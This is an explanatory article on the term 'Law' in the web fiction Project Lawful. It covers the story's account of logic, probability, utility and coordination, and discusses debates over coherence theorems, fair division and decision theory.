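# "Law" and "Lawful" in Project Lawful: dath ilan's name for coherent reasoning

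## Where the term comes from and what it means

"Law" is a term from *Project Lawful*, a long online story that Eliezer Yudkowsky and a pseudonymous co-author, lintamande, wrote between 2021 and 2023. It means the mathematics of correct reasoning: logic, probability, the theory of preference and choice, and the theory of how agents can cooperate so that all of them benefit. A person, god or machine is Lawful to the extent that its thinking agrees with that mathematics. Readers have since used the term on LessWrong, the web forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence that Yudkowsky founded.

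*Project Lawful* is glowfic, fiction in which authors take turns posting in a forum thread, each writing for their own characters. A small portrait beside each post shows the character's mood, and occasionally a post consists of only the portrait. The story passed a million words while still unfinished, and its opening thread has 4,482 posts. Many readers know it as *planecrash*, after its first scene, in which a young man named Keltham dies in a crash and wakes up in another world.

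Keltham comes from dath ilan (always in lower case), Yudkowsky's invented version of Earth, where slightly under a billion people coordinate unusually well and children learn the mathematics of Law at school. He wakes in Golarion, the world of the tabletop role-playing game Pathfinder, which lintamande had already reworked for earlier stories. He is in Cheliax, a totalitarian state under the rule of Hell, according to Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* page. His hosts hide the worst of this from him. He sees a poor medieval country that needs an industrial revolution, and tries to start one by lecturing selected students on logic.

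### The standard and the shortcut

Keltham gives his clearest account of the word during a lesson on fair division, in the thread subtitled *some dath ilani are more Chaotic than others, but*. He asks the class to imagine four students in a random line, with eight jellychips going to whoever stands second, and asks how many each student should expect on average. They immediately answer two, since each student is second a quarter of the time. Keltham had wanted them to work through all twenty-four possible orders, but a teacher from dath ilan may not tell a child that they reached a correct answer the wrong way, so he has to find a harder problem.

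A later example in the same lesson has twelve people holding identical tokens, and any eleven or twelve tokens brought together earn twelve jellychips. By symmetry, a fair share is one chip each. The rule Keltham is teaching gives the same answer by averaging how much a given person's arrival adds across every order in which the twelve could arrive. There are 479,001,600 orders. In 39,916,800 of them that person is the eleventh to arrive and adds all twelve chips; in the rest the person adds nothing. The average is 39,916,800 × 12 ÷ 479,001,600, which is 1. Symmetry is a much quicker way to solve this game, but Keltham's point is that students must "distinguish the Law that defines what the solution is" from clever ways of reaching the solution faster. Averaging over orders also works for games with no symmetry, and it explains why the shortcut works here.

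Medical testing gives a more familiar case. Suppose 1% of patients have some condition, a test detects 80% of those who have it, and the same test wrongly comes up positive for 9.6% of those who don't. A patient tests positive. Out of 10,000 such patients, 100 have the condition and 80 of them test positive; 9,900 are healthy and about 950 of them test positive too. So the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill is 80 out of roughly 1,030, or about 7.8%. Bayes' theorem is the general form of this calculation:

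P(ill | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

A busy doctor might skip the theorem and use a rule of thumb, such as "multiply the base rate by eight". Here that gives 8%, which is very close to the correct answer. For a condition that affects one patient in a thousand, it gives 0.8%, and the true figure is 0.83%. For a condition that affects one patient in five, it gives an impossible 160%, when the right answer is about 68%. Another doctor might reason that because the test catches 80% of cases, a positive result means an 80% chance of illness. On the original problem, that answer is 72 percentage points too high. Finding out where either rule fails requires comparing its answers with the correct probabilities.

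Estimates further from that figure also do worse when checked against outcomes. We can score each doctor's stated probability by the square of its gap from the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0, so that lower is better. Over many patients who test positive, a doctor who always states the probability *q* will average 0.072 + (*q* − 0.078)². The doctor who says 80% averages about 0.59. The one who says 8% averages almost exactly the minimum of 0.072, which no doctor with only the test result to go on can beat. The theorem's inputs have to come from elsewhere, however. If the patient also has symptoms, 1% was the wrong starting probability, and the answer will be wrong even if the arithmetic is right.

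LessWrong calls the habit of judging methods in this way "law-thinking", and compares the standard to physics and the method to engineering. The standard may be impossible to apply. LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* page gives the example of Solomonoff induction, which is optimal in theory but impossible to run. It is a scheme for learning from data that weighs every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones.

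Probability in this sense is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly an agent expects something. To choose between options, the agent also needs a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how much it prefers that outcome to others. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given such beliefs and preferences. In most versions, the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. These versions differ on whether the outcomes of an option include only what the act causes, or also what other agents do because they predicted it.

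The patient with the positive test shows how probability and utility combine. Suppose treatment always works but lowers the patient's utility by 10 units, while untreated illness lowers it by 100. Treating has an expected utility of −10 and waiting has 0.078 × −100, or −7.8, so waiting is slightly better. A doctor who believes the 80% figure gets −80 for waiting and treats everyone who tests positive. The arithmetic doesn't determine what the units should measure, so a poisoner could reverse the signs and still calculate correctly.

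### Lawful Evil

In Pathfinder, as in the mathematics, being Lawful doesn't depend on having good goals. The game sorts characters on two separate scales, from Lawful to Chaotic and from Good to Evil, and in Golarion their position on both scales determines where they go when they die. Glowfic Wiki's *Dungeons and Dragons* page lists nine destinations, one for each combination. Lawful souls go to Heaven if they were Good, to Hell if they were Evil, and to Axis if they were neither. Chaotic souls go to Elysium if they were Good and to the Abyss if they were Evil. Asmodeus, the god of Hell, is Lawful Evil.

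In the game's rules, the first scale is mostly about authority and freedom. In the rules text in Pathminder's *Pathfinder Player Companion*, defenders of chaos praise "unfettered personal freedom", and a character midway along the scale feels no compulsion either to obey or to rebel. The scale is also physically real in the setting. PathfinderWiki mentions spells that detect chaos and weapons that do more harm to the Lawful.

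The glowfic version of Golarion shifts the emphasis of Law from obedience to consistency. According to Glowfic Wiki, a Lawful god behaves in ways that other gods can check, as though it could show them its source code and they could confirm that no input would make it lie. A Chaotic god may be perfectly honest, but other gods can't verify this. Mortals can't show anyone their source code and mostly don't know it themselves, which is why they tend to have a muddled idea of Law and Chaos.

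This is close to dath ilan's sense of the word. If an agent's choices follow from a fixed structure, others can predict it and make agreements with it, whatever its aims. The gods Iomedae, Abadar and Asmodeus are all Lawful. Iomedae, who is also Good, is working to destroy the Evil afterlives. Abadar is the god of trade, and his priests have so few loyalties competing with "pure Law" that countries trust them to arbitrate disputes. Asmodeus is cruel and wants tyranny and slavery, but others can verify his word.

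Keltham himself links the game's word "chaotic" to dath ilan's mathematics in a shocked remark about behaviour "so chaotic that it violates coherence theorems". Coherence theorems show that agents that break certain rules of belief or preference can end up with a needless loss. In this usage, the most Chaotic agents are those whose choices no consistent set of preferences could explain.

He understands the other axis less well. Over lunch, after one of the early lessons in *some dath ilani are more Chaotic than others, but*, he warns his students about a trap for beginners. If the Law he has taught them ever seems to require destroying the universe, they should stop and talk to him or to somebody who works for Asmodeus. He wonders how Golarion can be in such a mess when it has "Very Serious Lawful Devils", and pictures one of them, Lrilatha, teleporting from one human blunder to the next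 with no time to fix anything properly. He assumes that a being so competent is trying to help.

The same lunch shows how much the two senses of "Lawful" can differ. Chelish students are disciplined, obedient and cheerful even when baffled, so they seem Lawful enough by the game's rulebook. They also tell Keltham that their teachers usually ask only questions that students should already be able to answer. He thinks this could be crippling the country's whole education system, because research begins with questions that nobody can answer yet. His own world, dath ilan, holds a yearly exercise in overthrowing the government. Its sense of "Lawful" keeps the game's emphasis on reliability but drops obedience, and Hell can use reliability as well as Heaven can. Another thread, in which Keltham teaches the Chelish basic chemistry under an interim contract, has the subtitle *happy days increasing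 the universe-conquering capabilities of Lawful Evil*.

### Earlier essays

Yudkowsky had been writing about thought as something lawful for well over a decade before *Project Lawful*, and he began with physics. In *Universal Law*, a 2007 essay, he describes how strange it was to discover rules with no exceptions. Everyday generalisations have exceptions, such as a buffalo with three legs, but conservation of momentum, as far as anyone knows, has never failed. When physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, only the human model changed, since Mercury's orbit had been following the better theory all along. Yudkowsky puts 80% confidence in the light-speed limit lasting another hundred thousand years, by which he means an 80% chance that it holds always and everywhere, not that it holds 80% of the time. Even in physics, the word "law" can mislead, as LessWrong's *universal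 law* page acknowledges, because it suggests an edict that stops things from doing as they wish, and nature has no such edicts.

A year later he turned to minds. *Lawful Creativity* (2008) addresses what looks like the best counterexample, the inventor who succeeds by breaking rules. The internal combustion engine was a brilliant idea, though it broke a sound rule of carriage design by setting fire to fuel inside a vehicle. If the carriage had merely burned, nobody would have admired the originality. Surprise isn't enough, since a million-to-one accident in a physics experiment is surprising but not creative. Yudkowsky defines a creative surprise as an idea that ranks high in one's preferences but low in one's search order, so it must be good at something no matter how many conventions it breaks.

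The essay ends with an attack on the notion that intelligence balances Order against Chaos, "as if cognitive science were a fantasy novel written by Roger Zelazny". For Yudkowsky, Order has all the structure and Chaos is just noise. *Lawful Intelligence* (2013), a LessWrong page he edited with a user named Grognor, describes intelligence as "a manifestation of Order rather than Chaos". Eight years later he was co-writing a fantasy novel with Law and Chaos in it, but his view of the words in their mathematical sense had not changed.

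The fullest statement of the idea outside fiction is *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). Yudkowsky wrote it in reply to David Chapman, a critic of rationalism who regards rationality as a set of tools for different situations and who doubted that an ideal nobody can reach, even in principle, is worth having. Yudkowsky uses the example of a maze. Every solvable maze has a shortest path, but a walker with a poor memory can't just choose it and does better to keep one hand on the left wall. That walker may even be right to turn left after the owner has truthfully said that the shortest path goes right, because leaving the wall once can mean circling an island of walls forever. The shortest path still exists, and knowing that the left-hand rule can give a longer route is a reason to write a mapping app.

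Chapman's side has a good reply, much of which Yudkowsky supplies himself. People who talk about ideals start to mistake their current recipe for the ideal. They send someone in a wheelchair down the "best" path even though it has stairs, or sink a firm by assuming that mortgage defaults are independent because that makes the mathematics neater. Yudkowsky grants that this happens, but responds by treating a Law first of all as a fact. For example, no heat engine beats the limit that the physicist Sadi Carnot worked out, whether or not an engineer finds it useful to think about Carnot.

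The maze comparison answers the complaint about unreachable ideals, but it works so well because distance in a maze can be measured without knowing what anyone wants. Reasoning needs a counterpart to distance. Expected score is a decent candidate for belief, as with the two doctors. For choice the candidate is utility, but it is much less obvious that every sensible agent must have a utility function than that every maze has a shortest path.

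Little of the mathematics in *Project Lawful* is new. The story added a single name for the collection, a syllabus, and a list of parts: Validity, which is logic; Probability; Utility; and Coordination, which Keltham calls less beautiful than the first three but important in practice. *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful*, a reader's index, has seventeen entries, including two on probability, two on utility, two on cooperation and one on how to relate to one's own beliefs. For several entries, it cites Yudkowsky's older essays as the source. In the first probability lecture, Keltham describes everything so far as an attempt to show the class "what Law is at all".

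He has woken in a universe with magic, and he can't be certain that its physics matches his own. He also tells them that he is much more confident that Validity, Probability and Utility hold in Golarion than that he knows why its snowflakes have six sides.

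## What Law asks of a single reasoner: logic, probability and utility

Keltham is so confident because he thinks mathematics singles out these three structures. The method is to list a few properties that any good system of reasoning should have, then prove that only one system has them all. If that works, careful thinkers in Golarion and dath ilan should arrive at the same logic, the same rules for probability and the same theory of preference, even if nothing else about their worlds matches. The method works least well for logic, which Keltham teaches first.

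### Validity

An argument is valid if there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. "All devils are Lawful and Lrilatha is a devil, so Lrilatha is Lawful" is valid. "All devils are Lawful and Lrilatha is Lawful, so Lrilatha is a devil" is invalid. Its conclusion happens to be true, but the same reasoning would also conclude that Iomedae, who is Lawful but not a devil, is a devil. In Keltham's class, a claim about the make-up of a wizard academy is not a validity because one can coherently imagine an academy with a different make-up.

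Nobody can inspect every possible situation, so logicians use proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* calls a conclusion derivable if it can be deduced from the premises, and a system sound if it derives only valid conclusions. First-order logic has "and", "not" and "if", and can also make claims about all or some of the things in a domain, though not about all collections of those things. It is sound, and Kurt Gödel proved the converse, that every valid first-order argument has a proof. Per Lindström later showed that any more expressive logic lacks at least one of two properties that first-order logic has. Keltham probably has results like these in mind when he treats first-order logic as special.

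First-order logic can't uniquely describe the whole numbers. Consider three rules: every number has a successor, no two numbers share a successor, and 0 is the only number that isn't a successor. The ordinary numbers satisfy these rules, but so do the ordinary numbers plus three extra objects in a ring, each the successor of the one before. The usual first-order axioms, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, rule out the ring because they imply that no number comes three steps after itself.

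But no list of first-order axioms can rule out every intruder. Take all the first-order truths about the ordinary numbers, and add a name, *c*, with the claims that *c* is greater than 0, greater than 1, greater than 2 and so on. If these statements could not all be true together, then by Gödel's result there would be a proof of a contradiction from them. A proof has finitely many steps, so it would use only finitely many of the claims about *c*. But any finite number of those claims is true of some large enough ordinary number, so no such proof exists. Some structure therefore satisfies the whole list and contains a "number" larger than every ordinary one.

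The missing statement, as Yudkowsky explains in *Logical Pinpointing*, is that there is only one chain of numbers, the one starting from 0. Stating this requires second-order logic, which allows claims about collections, such as the rule that any collection containing 0 and the successor of each of its members contains every number. Applied to the collection of ordinary numbers, this rule excludes *c*. But no mechanical set of proof rules can derive everything that follows from second-order premises. A speaker in Yudkowsky's *Second-Order Logic* asks what it could mean "to believe something whose consequences you can't derive".

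First-order logic therefore suits someone who insists on proofs for all valid arguments, unless they also want to talk about the whole numbers and nothing else. Ordinary reasoning doesn't clearly favour either logic. If there is at least one star, and at least two, and at least three, and so on for every number, then there are surely infinitely many stars. Yet no finite set of those premises is enough to establish this, so the argument isn't valid in first-order logic. Lindström's theorem settles the choice only for people who have already decided which properties they can't do without. There is also no bet that a second-order logician is bound to lose, whereas arguments of that kind do exist for Keltham's other two subjects, probability and utility.

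### Probability

Suppose an agent will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It buys both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent loses $0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. If the agent instead sells both tickets at $0.45 each, it collects $0.90 and must pay out $1, so it loses $0.10. An agent that buys and sells each ticket at the same price can avoid both losses only if its two prices add up to $1, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1.

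In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to expected utility, Yudkowsky anticipates the obvious objection that no sane bookmaker buys and sells bets at the same price. He agrees that doing so would be a bad idea in practice, because the people most eager to take a bet often know something the bookmaker doesn't. So he also makes the argument with apples. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will give up one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 is 1.04. Someone whose probabilities add up to only 0.9 will refuse to swap one apple for a guaranteed 1.1, because 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99.

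The apple example needs no bookmaker, but it assumes that the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by some number and adds up the results. An agent might not have a single number for rain. If it buys rain tickets only at $0.40 or less and sells them only at $0.60 or more, nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

A similar argument links the probabilities of connected events. Suppose the agent prices a $1 ticket on rain at $0.60. It prices a second $1 ticket, on the match being cancelled, at $0.70, refunded if the day is dry. It prices a third, on both rain and a cancelled match, at $0.20, when the price should be 0.60 × 0.70, or $0.42. An opponent sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third. The agent loses $4 if the day is dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead.

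All these prices are set at a single moment, so they don't yet show that an agent must update by Bayes' theorem when it learns something. Showing that requires a loss spread over time, and the philosopher David Lewis devised one. Suppose the last price is corrected to $0.42, but the agent will value a ticket on the match being off at only $0.50 once it sees rain. An opponent who knows this sells the agent the refundable ticket for $0.70 today and buys it back for $0.50 if it rains. The opponent also sells the agent, for 6 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if it rains. If the day is dry, the agent loses 6 cents. If it rains, the agent gains 4 cents on the small ticket and loses 20 on the refundable one, a net loss of 16 cents.

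Lewis's argument assumes that the agent has a fixed rule for revising its beliefs, that its opponent knows the rule, and that the agent is willing to trade at the new price when the time comes. An agent without such a rule may be unwise, but the argument doesn't give its opponent a certain profit. Someone who sees rain and realises that yesterday's $0.70 was badly thought out may even be right to depart from it.

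### Utility

For preferences, Keltham starts with ordering. Yudkowsky makes the same point with an example about somebody who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions on pizza. About to receive a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then switches for free to onions and again to mushrooms. They end up with the slice they would have received anyway and are a penny poorer. The example shows only that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, not which topping is best.

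Keltham then moves to goods that come in quantities. He asks his students to imagine feeding fruit to a large crowd, so that the tenth banana is worth as much as the first. The example is someone who will trade two apples for one banana, two bananas for one cherry, and two cherries for one apple.

A sensible person could trade at any one of these rates, since even preferring one cherry to two bananas breaks no Law. But someone who accepts all three rates could trade eight apples for four bananas, the bananas for two cherries, and the cherries for one apple, a loss of seven apples.

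One of the students sees that three kinds of fruit should have only two independent exchange rates. Once the agent has fixed apples against bananas and bananas against cherries, the rate between apples and cherries follows. Each new fruit adds one free choice. With ten fruits there are 45 pairs to trade, but the agent has only nine free choices, which amount to setting a price in cherries for each of the other nine fruits.

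Consistent exchange rates are equivalent to a price list. Suppose a banana costs 12 cherries and an apple costs 6. If the agent makes only trades that don't lower the value of its basket at those prices, no series of trades can leave it with less of one fruit and no more of any other, because that basket would be worth less. Conversely, if the rates are consistent, each fruit's price can be the number of cherries it trades for. If a banana trades for 12 cherries and an apple for 6, two apples must buy one banana. If it took three, a trader could turn one banana into 12 cherries, the cherries into two apples, and the apples into only two-thirds of a banana.

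The same argument applies to things other than cherries and money. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one person, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant when ten more such machines are available, the same money could have saved thirty people. An administrator who never wastes lives like this behaves as though a life had a consistent price, even if they find the idea repugnant. Utility is the general form of such a price. Its units don't matter, because doubling every utility changes no choices.

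Keltham then tells the class that they trusted him too readily. He describes a trader who will buy a banana for 11 cherries or sell one for 14, but won't trade in either direction at 12 or 13. Nobody can pump this trader for cherries, because the trader gains three on every round trip. Yet no single price explains what the trader does. If a banana were worth 12½ cherries to the trader, for example, selling one for 13 and buying one for 12 would both be good deals, but the trader refuses both.

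A student adds the missing condition, that a trader should never miss a way to trade up. If somebody offers 13 cherries for a banana and then offers a banana for 12 cherries, the trader ought to accept both and end up a cherry ahead. Keltham agrees that this condition, together with never being traded down, is equivalent to having a price in cherries for everything.

Whether the student is right depends on what the trader knows. If the trader knows that both offers are coming, the choice is between a banana and a banana plus one cherry, and refusing is a mistake. But the trader can accept both trades without having a price for bananas, as long as they prefer more cherries to fewer and do not mind holding 13 cherries instead of a banana for a while. The student has shown that always judging each trade alone is a mistake, but not that the trader needs a price for bananas.

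Now suppose the trader is offered 13 cherries for the banana and doesn't know what offers will follow. If none do, accepting leaves the trader with 13 cherries instead of a banana, which they regard as neither better nor worse, so they don't see refusing as a loss. Someone with a fixed price of 12½ cherries does have an advantage, because they would accept both offers as they came and gain a cherry without any foresight. But calling that policy better in every case assumes that 13 cherries and a banana are comparable, which is the point in dispute.

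### The dispute over completeness

Keltham's trader has what decision theorists call incomplete preferences. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Any improvement to one option ends exact indifference, so someone indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh. The trader has no preference between a banana and 12 cherries, and still has none when another cherry is added. The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls this a preferential gap in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg may make no difference.

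Completeness is one of four axioms in the best-known theorem about expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The others are transitivity (if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), independence (mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the agent's preference between them) and continuity (a small enough chance of something worse or better can't outweigh everything else). An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Thornley objects that the theorem doesn't show that an agent who violates the axioms will lose anything by it. Showing that also requires money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent acts.

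Yudkowsky illustrates the independence axiom with a money pump. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is a coin flip for the right to play the first. In terms of utility, both choices depend on whether an extra $4 million is worth at least a ninth as much as the first million, so the answer should be the same. Suppose a switch is set to the $1 million gamble. Before the coin flip, a player with these preferences pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up in their favour, they pay another penny to move it back.

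A player who foresaw this would keep the first penny, but would have to either forgo the gamble they preferred before the flip or bind themselves not to switch back. People still argue about independence on LessWrong, where an essay called *On The Independence Axiom* appeared in March 2026.

The pump for completeness, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, works in a similar way. The trader starts with a banana and one cherry, swaps them for 13 cherries, and later swaps the 13 cherries for a banana, having no preference either way in each swap. The trader has lost a cherry, but nothing forced either swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, a trader who has given up a banana and a cherry keeps the 13 cherries when offered a banana alone.

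This policy blocks every pump of that kind. Thornley also proves that following it never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out its later choices before making earlier ones. Without that foresight, it might turn down an option and then find that every remaining option is worse. Thornley would blame such a loss on ignorance rather than on the agent's preferences.

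Yudkowsky replied that he could complete the preferences himself. Wherever an agent had no preference, he would swap its goods in whichever direction helped the money pump, and he didn't expect it to object. That assumes the agent always accepts such swaps, which Thornley's policy rules out. The mathematician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument for expected utility, doesn't help here because it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The pizza example doesn't establish transitivity either. It rules out circular preferences, but someone can prefer A to B and B to C, yet have no preference between A and C, without any circle.

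Thornley has the better case on the narrow question of theorems, and Yudkowsky had conceded part of it in advance. A footnote in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes its demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". The strongest defence of those arguments is probably *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), in which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. But as Thornley notes, the pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if the argument for completeness fails, it undermines them too. Gustafsson is also defending a claim about what rationality requires, and an agent may not meet those requirements.

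An agent can also fail the student's test by passing up gains. An appendix to *There are no coherence theorems* quotes an exercise Yudkowsky once suggested, which was to find a way to pump money from an agent "or present it with money that it would pass up". The researcher John Wentworth has argued on both sides of this question. His *Why Subagents?* (2019) points out that a committee whose members each have a veto can avoid being pumped without having a single utility function. Keltham's trader could be such a committee. If one member values a banana at 11 cherries and the other at 14, they will agree to buy at 11 and sell at 14, and one of them will block any trade at a price in between.

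In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members should want to bargain their vetoes away. Suppose the committee will get one offer tomorrow, equally likely to be a chance to sell a banana for 13 cherries or to buy one for 12. With vetoes, no trade happens. If the members agree to accept either offer, the one who values bananas at 11 cherries gains two cherries' worth from a sale or loses one from a purchase, and the reverse is true for the other member. Each gains half a cherry on average, so both should agree, and from then on the committee trades as though a banana had a price between 12 and 13 cherries.

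This is a better argument for prices than the student's, because the committee needs to know only the odds, not the actual offers. But its members must have exact values of their own, agree about the odds and keep to the deal when it goes against them. A person torn between an egg and an album may contain no such members. In 2023 Sami Petersen gave a formal rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. Petersen proved that an agent following the rule can avoid dominated plans, and argued that following it needn't fill in all the gaps in the agent's preferences. The trader can agree to tomorrow's deal on bananas and still have no view about the egg and the album.

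## What Law asks of agents who deal with each other: fairness, promises and threats

A committee whose members give up their vetoes has to agree on how to share the gains, and each member has to trust the others to keep the deal even when it leaves them worse off. These problems belong to Coordination, which Keltham puts last in his list of the parts of Law but starts teaching early. *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful* lists a lesson on negotiation before anything on probability or utility, and two lectures on cooperation later.

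### Fairness

Three people hold tokens marked 2, 3 and 5. Any group that pools its tokens receives jellychips equal to the product of their numbers, so all three together receive 30. To find a fair share for the holder of the 5, a student named Ione adds up what every group containing that token would receive, 5 + 10 + 15 + 30, and divides by four to get 15. The same method would give 12 jellychips to the holder of the 2 and 13½ to the holder of the 3, for a total of 40½, which is more than the 30 available.

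Another student, Asmodia, counts only what each person adds on arriving, and averages over the six orders in which they could arrive.

| Order of arrival | The 2 adds | The 3 adds | The 5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 2, 5, 3 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 5 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 3, 5, 2 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 5, 2, 3 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 10 | 13 |

These averages are Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published the rule in 1953. The usual formula saves work by grouping together the orders in which the same people arrive before person *i*:

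φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of people, v(S) is what a group S can earn by itself, and the sum covers every group that leaves out person *i*, including the empty group. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before person *i*. For the holder of the 5, the formula gives ⅓ × 5 + ⅙ × 8 + ⅙ × 12 + ⅓ × 24, which is 13.

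Keltham offers four conditions that any fair rule should meet. Identical participants get identical shares, the shares add up to the whole, a person's share of two games combined is the sum of their shares in each, and anyone who never adds anything gets nothing. Shapley proved that only his rule meets all four, and the token example shows why. Separately, the tokens earn 2, 3 and 5 chips. Pooling the 2 and the 3 earns one extra chip, the 2 and the 5 earn three extra, and the 3 and the 5 earn seven extra. That accounts for 21 chips, and the other nine appear only when all three people take part. Each bonus must be split equally among the people it depends on, because they are interchangeable in producing it and nobody else adds to it. The holder of the 5 therefore gets 5 + 1½ + 3½ + 3, which is 13 again.

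The symmetry shortcut for the game with twelve identical tokens needs only the first two conditions. When the tokens are marked 2, 3 and 5, those two conditions don't determine the shares, but the full rule covers both games.

One student asks what rules out an even split. It meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth. If somebody with a blank, worthless token joined the group, an even split would give them 7½ of the 30 chips, and the others could reasonably refuse to let them in. This is a good argument for the fourth condition among traders who are free to leave, though a family dividing food with a baby might reject it.

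Without the blank token, the threat of leaving also gives no reason to prefer Shapley's answer to an even split. An even split gives the holders of the 3 and the 5 a total of 20 chips, more than the 15 they could make by leaving together. There is also no Dutch book against people who always split evenly, since they collect all 30 chips and nobody can trade them into a loss. The mathematics determines what is fair only after someone has chosen the conditions, so Keltham's Law of fairness has weaker support than his Law of probability.

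Other attractive conditions lead to other answers. In September 2022, a LessWrong writer called Diffractor proposed the ROSE value for games in which participants can hurt each other. Suppose Bob can work for himself, earning 6 for himself and nothing for Alice, or work on a joint project that earns 2 for him and 10 for her. An older solution, the CoCo value, starts from the outcome that puts Bob furthest ahead of Alice and evenly splits whatever they gain by cooperating instead. Starting from 6 and 0, they gain 6 in total, so Bob ends up with 9 and Alice with 3. If Bob also has a button that destroys 20 units of Alice's wealth at no loss to himself, the starting point becomes 6 and −20, and the solution gives Bob 19 and Alice −7. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob just enough to match the best he could do for himself, so they get 6 each with or without the button.

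Diffractor proved that this is the only solution meeting five conditions in cases like Bob's, where the other person can do nothing except pay. One condition is that costless threats make no difference. But suppose Bob has baked a loaf worth $3 to Alice, and can only give it to her or throw it away. The Shapley value gives him $1.50, since neither can gain anything alone. The ROSE value gives him nothing, or perhaps a penny to make him give her the loaf, so he can't recover the cost of the flour unless they agree on a price before he bakes. Diffractor wasn't sure the search for a threat-resistant solution was over.

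### Promises

Agreeing on shares is not much use if people don't deliver them. The standard puzzle here is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will take them to town only if the driver expects them to pay $1,000 on arrival. Under causal decision theory, the usual academic theory, an agent considers only what its act will cause. A traveller who reasons this way won't pay once in town, because the rescue has already happened and paying gains them nothing. The driver foresees this and drives on. A promise makes no difference, because the traveller would have no reason to keep it.

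Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, the traveller should choose as if deciding what their reasoning will conclude everywhere that someone runs or predicts it. The driver has already predicted that reasoning in the desert. If it concludes that the traveller should pay, the traveller survives and loses $1,000. On this theory, keeping one's word follows from the same rule as every other choice.

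It follows only if others can predict the choice. Suppose the rescue is worth $1 million to the traveller and the driver's prediction is right with probability *a*. A traveller who would pay expects *a* × $999,000, and one who wouldn't expects (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000. Paying is better if *a* is slightly above one half, but if the driver flips a coin, a traveller who would pay does $500 worse on average than one who wouldn't. The driver has to predict more accurately when the favour is worth less. If the ride is worth $1,500, paying makes sense only when the driver is right more than three-quarters of the time.

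Programs that read each other's source code can do better than a driver reading faces. Keltham's second cooperation lecture draws on Löb's theorem, a result in logic that can secure a deal between such programs. Suppose each program gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, and otherwise cheats. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, both would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So the proof exists, and both programs cooperate. Against a program that always cheats, either one would find no such proof and would cheat too.

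With people, it is much less clear what follows from the theory. One driver might work through the traveller's reasoning in detail, while another might only have noticed that people in expensive boots tend to pay. Under functional decision theory, the traveller should pay the first driver but has no such reason to pay the second, whose prediction depends on the boots. Drivers could fall anywhere between these two, and in a 2019 critique the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the right choice under the theory must flip somewhere along that range, although nothing important seems to change at that point.

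MacAskill also questioned whether there is always a fact about which calculation a physical system is performing. He imagined two calculators that are identical except that one displays a minus sign whenever the other doesn't. Whether they are doing the same sums depends on what their users take the sign to mean. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged that they lacked a general account of what would follow if a calculation had a different result. Their theory could still be right about the first driver despite such gaps, but it lacks part of the exact standard that Keltham says Law provides and shortcuts approximate.

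### Threats

The ultimatum game raises problems of both fairness and prediction. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. As Yudkowsky explains in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), a causal decision theorist will accept $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this will offer $1. If the proposer is a causal decision theorist, a responder known to refuse anything below $9 will get $9. When both players can reason about each other's policies, neither has an obvious right to make such a demand.

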